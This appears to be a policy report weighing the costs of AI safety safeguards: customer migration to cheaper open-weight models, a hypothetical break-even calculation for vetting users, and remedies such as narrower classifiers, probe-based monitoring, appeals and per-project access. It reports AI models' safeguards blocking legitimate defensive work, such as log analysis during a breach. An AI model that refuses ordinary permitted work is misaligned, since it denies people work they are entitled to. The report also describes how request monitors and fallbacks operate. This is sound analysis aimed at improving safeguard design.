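Some American companies have moved work to Chinese and other open-weight models, but most of those that explain why say they did it to save money. The shift began well before Fable 5. According to Quartz (2026), US companies on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since early February, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025. OpenRouter's analyst said these models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones.

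Lindy, a start-up, moved all its Claude traffic to the Chinese model DeepSeek and expects to save millions of dollars. Fortune (2026) reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending, partly by steering employees to Chinese models. Neither company gave safeguards as the reason.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, tries to measure the effect of the June suspension. It finds that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6% two weeks later, while the share of Z.ai's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%. Several things make the effect look larger than it probably was:

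- Anthropic's share was 19.1% in the week before the launch, so about half of the fall only reversed a brief jump.
- Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the suspension began, and a good, cheap new model would have attracted users anyway.
- GLM's share didn't really start at zero. The article's own daily figures have an older GLM model handling between 1% and 2% of the traffic in early June.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusually likely to switch, since the marketplace exists to make switching easy.

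Spending data from a wider group of businesses show little sign that customers left Anthropic in large numbers. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, which handles business payments. In July, the month Fable 5 came back, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%, the biggest gain of any AI company. The share paying for platforms that serve open-weight models also rose, from 4.5% in January to 6.1%. These figures measure how many businesses pay, not how much each one spends, so a business that moved half its work elsewhere would still appear as an Anthropic customer.

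Some businesses are building their own models on Chinese ones. Thomson Reuters moved document review from Claude to a model it built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Its technology chief said companies don't need ever larger and more expensive models to get useful results. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, built its newest model on Kimi K3.

The best direct evidence of how safeguards affect customers comes from Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models. He told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Perla's company benefits when customers use several models, but Anthropic evidently took such complaints seriously, since it advertised fewer interventions as a main feature of Fable 5.1.

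European companies have also had reason to worry, but most still choose an AI provider mainly on performance and value for money, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Regulated sectors such as finance and energy are more concerned about depending on one country.

Customers seem to be keeping the American models for difficult work, sending routine work to cheaper ones and making sure they can move more if they have to. Safeguards probably speed up this shift a little, but nobody has published data that separate their effect from that of price.

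### A hypothetical break-even calculation

A developer can roughly estimate whether vetting is worth its cost. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has 10 attackers and 10,000 legitimate users, who each get $2,000 of value from it in a year. Vetting stops 70% of the attackers, drives away 15% of the legitimate users and costs $50 a check.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Legitimate users driven away | 1,500 |
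| Value they lose | $3 million |
| Cost of 10,010 checks | About $0.5 million |
| Total cost | About $3.5 million |
| Attackers stopped | 7 |
| Cost per attacker stopped | About $500,000 |

Vetting is worth its cost if each attacker it stops would otherwise have done more than about $500,000 of harm. If half of those attackers find an equally good model elsewhere, vetting prevents only 3.5 attacks, and the harm per attack needed to break even doubles to $1 million.

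Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change | Break-even harm per attacker |
|---|---|
| Each check costs $25 | About $460,000 |
| Vetting drives away 7.5% of legitimate users | About $290,000 |
| There is only one attacker | About $5 million |
| The developer checks only the 1,000 users who need risky abilities, and all 10 attackers are among them | About $50,000 |

The developer gains little from cheaper checks and much more from losing fewer honest users. It gains most from not vetting people who never need a dangerous ability, which is the strongest argument for vetting people only when they ask for one.

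A user who moves to a rival model that is nearly as good loses much less than $2,000. But if that user was protecting a hospital's network, the patients lose something too, and the calculation leaves that out. It also leaves out any cost of vetting to the 8,500 users who stay. If delays and mistaken blocks cost each of them $100, the break-even point rises by about $120,000.

Harm is even harder to estimate than cost, because most attackers do little damage and a few do an enormous amount. If 99 attackers in 100 did no harm and the other caused $100 million in damage, the average would be $1 million per attacker, but a developer could watch for years without seeing the harmful one. The three in ten attackers who get past the checks may also be the most skilled, so stopping 70% of attackers may prevent much less than 70% of the harm.

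Finally, the developer and its customers bear the burden of the checks, while most of the people the checks protect from attacks have never heard of either. A company that considered only its own profits would therefore vet too little.

### The commercial case and the security case

The commercial case is strongest when it also concerns security. An attacker can use a stolen account or an open-weight model with no safeguards, while an honest company usually obeys the rules and accepts refusals. If the company gets tired of them, it moves to a model that no developer monitors. The original developer then loses the revenue that pays for safeguards and the chance to notice when a thief takes over the customer's account. On this view, blocking work that another model will do makes the public slightly less safe, as well as making the product worse.

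The security case for the measures rests on Anthropic's judgment that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find anywhere else. A biologist who gets an answer from a weaker model loses some time, which is a much smaller harm than an epidemic that can't be reversed. The wide margin also gave most customers the model sooner. The realistic alternative in June was no public release, so it is fairer to compare Fable 5 with that than with a version that had no false positives.

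Each case is convincing for a different kind of request. GLM-5.2 could analyse Hugging Face's logs, so blocking that work on Claude protected nobody. But blocking exploit development on Fable 5 probably did protect people, because no open-weight model could match Mythos 5 at it. Sacks's argument is therefore right about tasks that Chinese models can do, but it isn't a reason to remove limits on other tasks.

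The second group is shrinking. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC in the summer that Chinese models were six to nine months behind the best American ones. A developer should expect many of its cybersecurity blocks to become pointless within a year, and should test whether each block is still useful instead of waiting for customers to complain. Biology blocks should stay in place longer, because more people would die if the developer removed one too early.

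### Ways to lower the cost

No single remedy deals with every cost in the first table.

| Remedy | Cost it lowers most | What it leaves | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower classifiers | Blocked everyday work | Professional work that closely resembles an attack | More harmful requests get through |
| Customer-run controls | Lost privacy | Blocked requests | The customer ignores the alerts, or is the attacker |
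| Privacy-preserving detection | Lost privacy | Blocked requests | The developer has less evidence |
| Faster appeals | Delay | The original mistake | Attackers appeal too |
| Access for one project | Exclusion and blocked professional work | Mistakes that affect ordinary users | The applicant lies about the project |

Narrower classifiers should come first because they help everyone, including people who would never apply for anything. A classifier that looks mainly for dangerous-sounding topics will keep stopping defenders, who use the same words as attackers. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests judging a request by five properties:

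- how directly the answer would contribute to an attack
- how much harm that attack could do
- how technically difficult the task is
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such things

Hugging Face's request does well on this test. Explaining what an attacker has already done helps defenders a great deal and does little to help a new attack, and security teams do it routinely. A request to turn the same log into a working tool would do much worse, even though it would contain the same malicious code.

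Developers can also spend more effort on the difficult cases. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that Anthropic checks every request to Claude Opus 5 with a probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, and uses a second model to judge only what the probe flags. Flagged cybersecurity requests fall back to Opus 4.8 less often than they do on Fable 5. But the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a harmless question can still trigger a fallback if the user attaches a document full of attack code.

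Customer-run controls, such as the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that Anthropic announced in September, address privacy concerns. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, as saying that the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic runs the detection. Customers can choose separately whether to store the data, hold the encryption keys and rule out human review by Anthropic. Anthropic planned to make the system widely available in the autumn. It doesn't charge for the system, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storing and moving the data.

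Anthropic says none of the system's options changes how the model behaves, so a bank that adopts all of them will still see the same mistaken blocks. Anthropic also designed the system with some of the world's largest companies, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. A small firm with nobody to read alerts at night or on weekends will get much less out of it.

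With privacy-preserving detection, such as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, a customer who thinks an alert is wrong can investigate it using its own records and then choose what to share with OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders had no way to check the system's central claim when OpenAI announced it in August. OpenAI published a technical white paper on 22 September, according to the reference list in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026). Experts can check the design in the white paper for mistakes, but a customer such as a bank also needs proof that OpenAI's servers are running the software the paper describes.

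Faster appeals would have helped Hugging Face more than any privacy system. Anthropic's target of two days for its lowest level of verified access is reasonable in normal times but far too slow during a breach, since Hugging Face's attacker got through several clusters in a weekend. A developer could run an emergency desk that answers within an hour and relaxes the relevant blocks for 48 hours. To keep out attackers posing as victims, the desk should serve only organisations it has already checked and call them back on a number it has on file. Signing up should be free and quick, so that the rural hospital can do it too.

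A further step is to grant access for a single project, which suits people whose work a general classifier will always flag. In June, OpenAI said it was working with business customers on access matched to the risk of a particular customer, user or workload. Such a permission might have let Hugging Face's security team use its own accounts to analyze malware and logs for two weeks, but not to get help attacking outside systems. Someone who stole one of those accounts would gain little, and the permission would soon expire.

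Approving individual jobs could also let in some of the small firms that the current rules exclude. A new company that can't prove a year of history may still be able to show a signed contract for one client's systems, and the developer risks much less by approving that job than by approving the company for everything it might do later. The permission has to be easy to extend, though, because investigators often find a second hacked machine while examining the first, and they shouldn't have to apply again to examine it.
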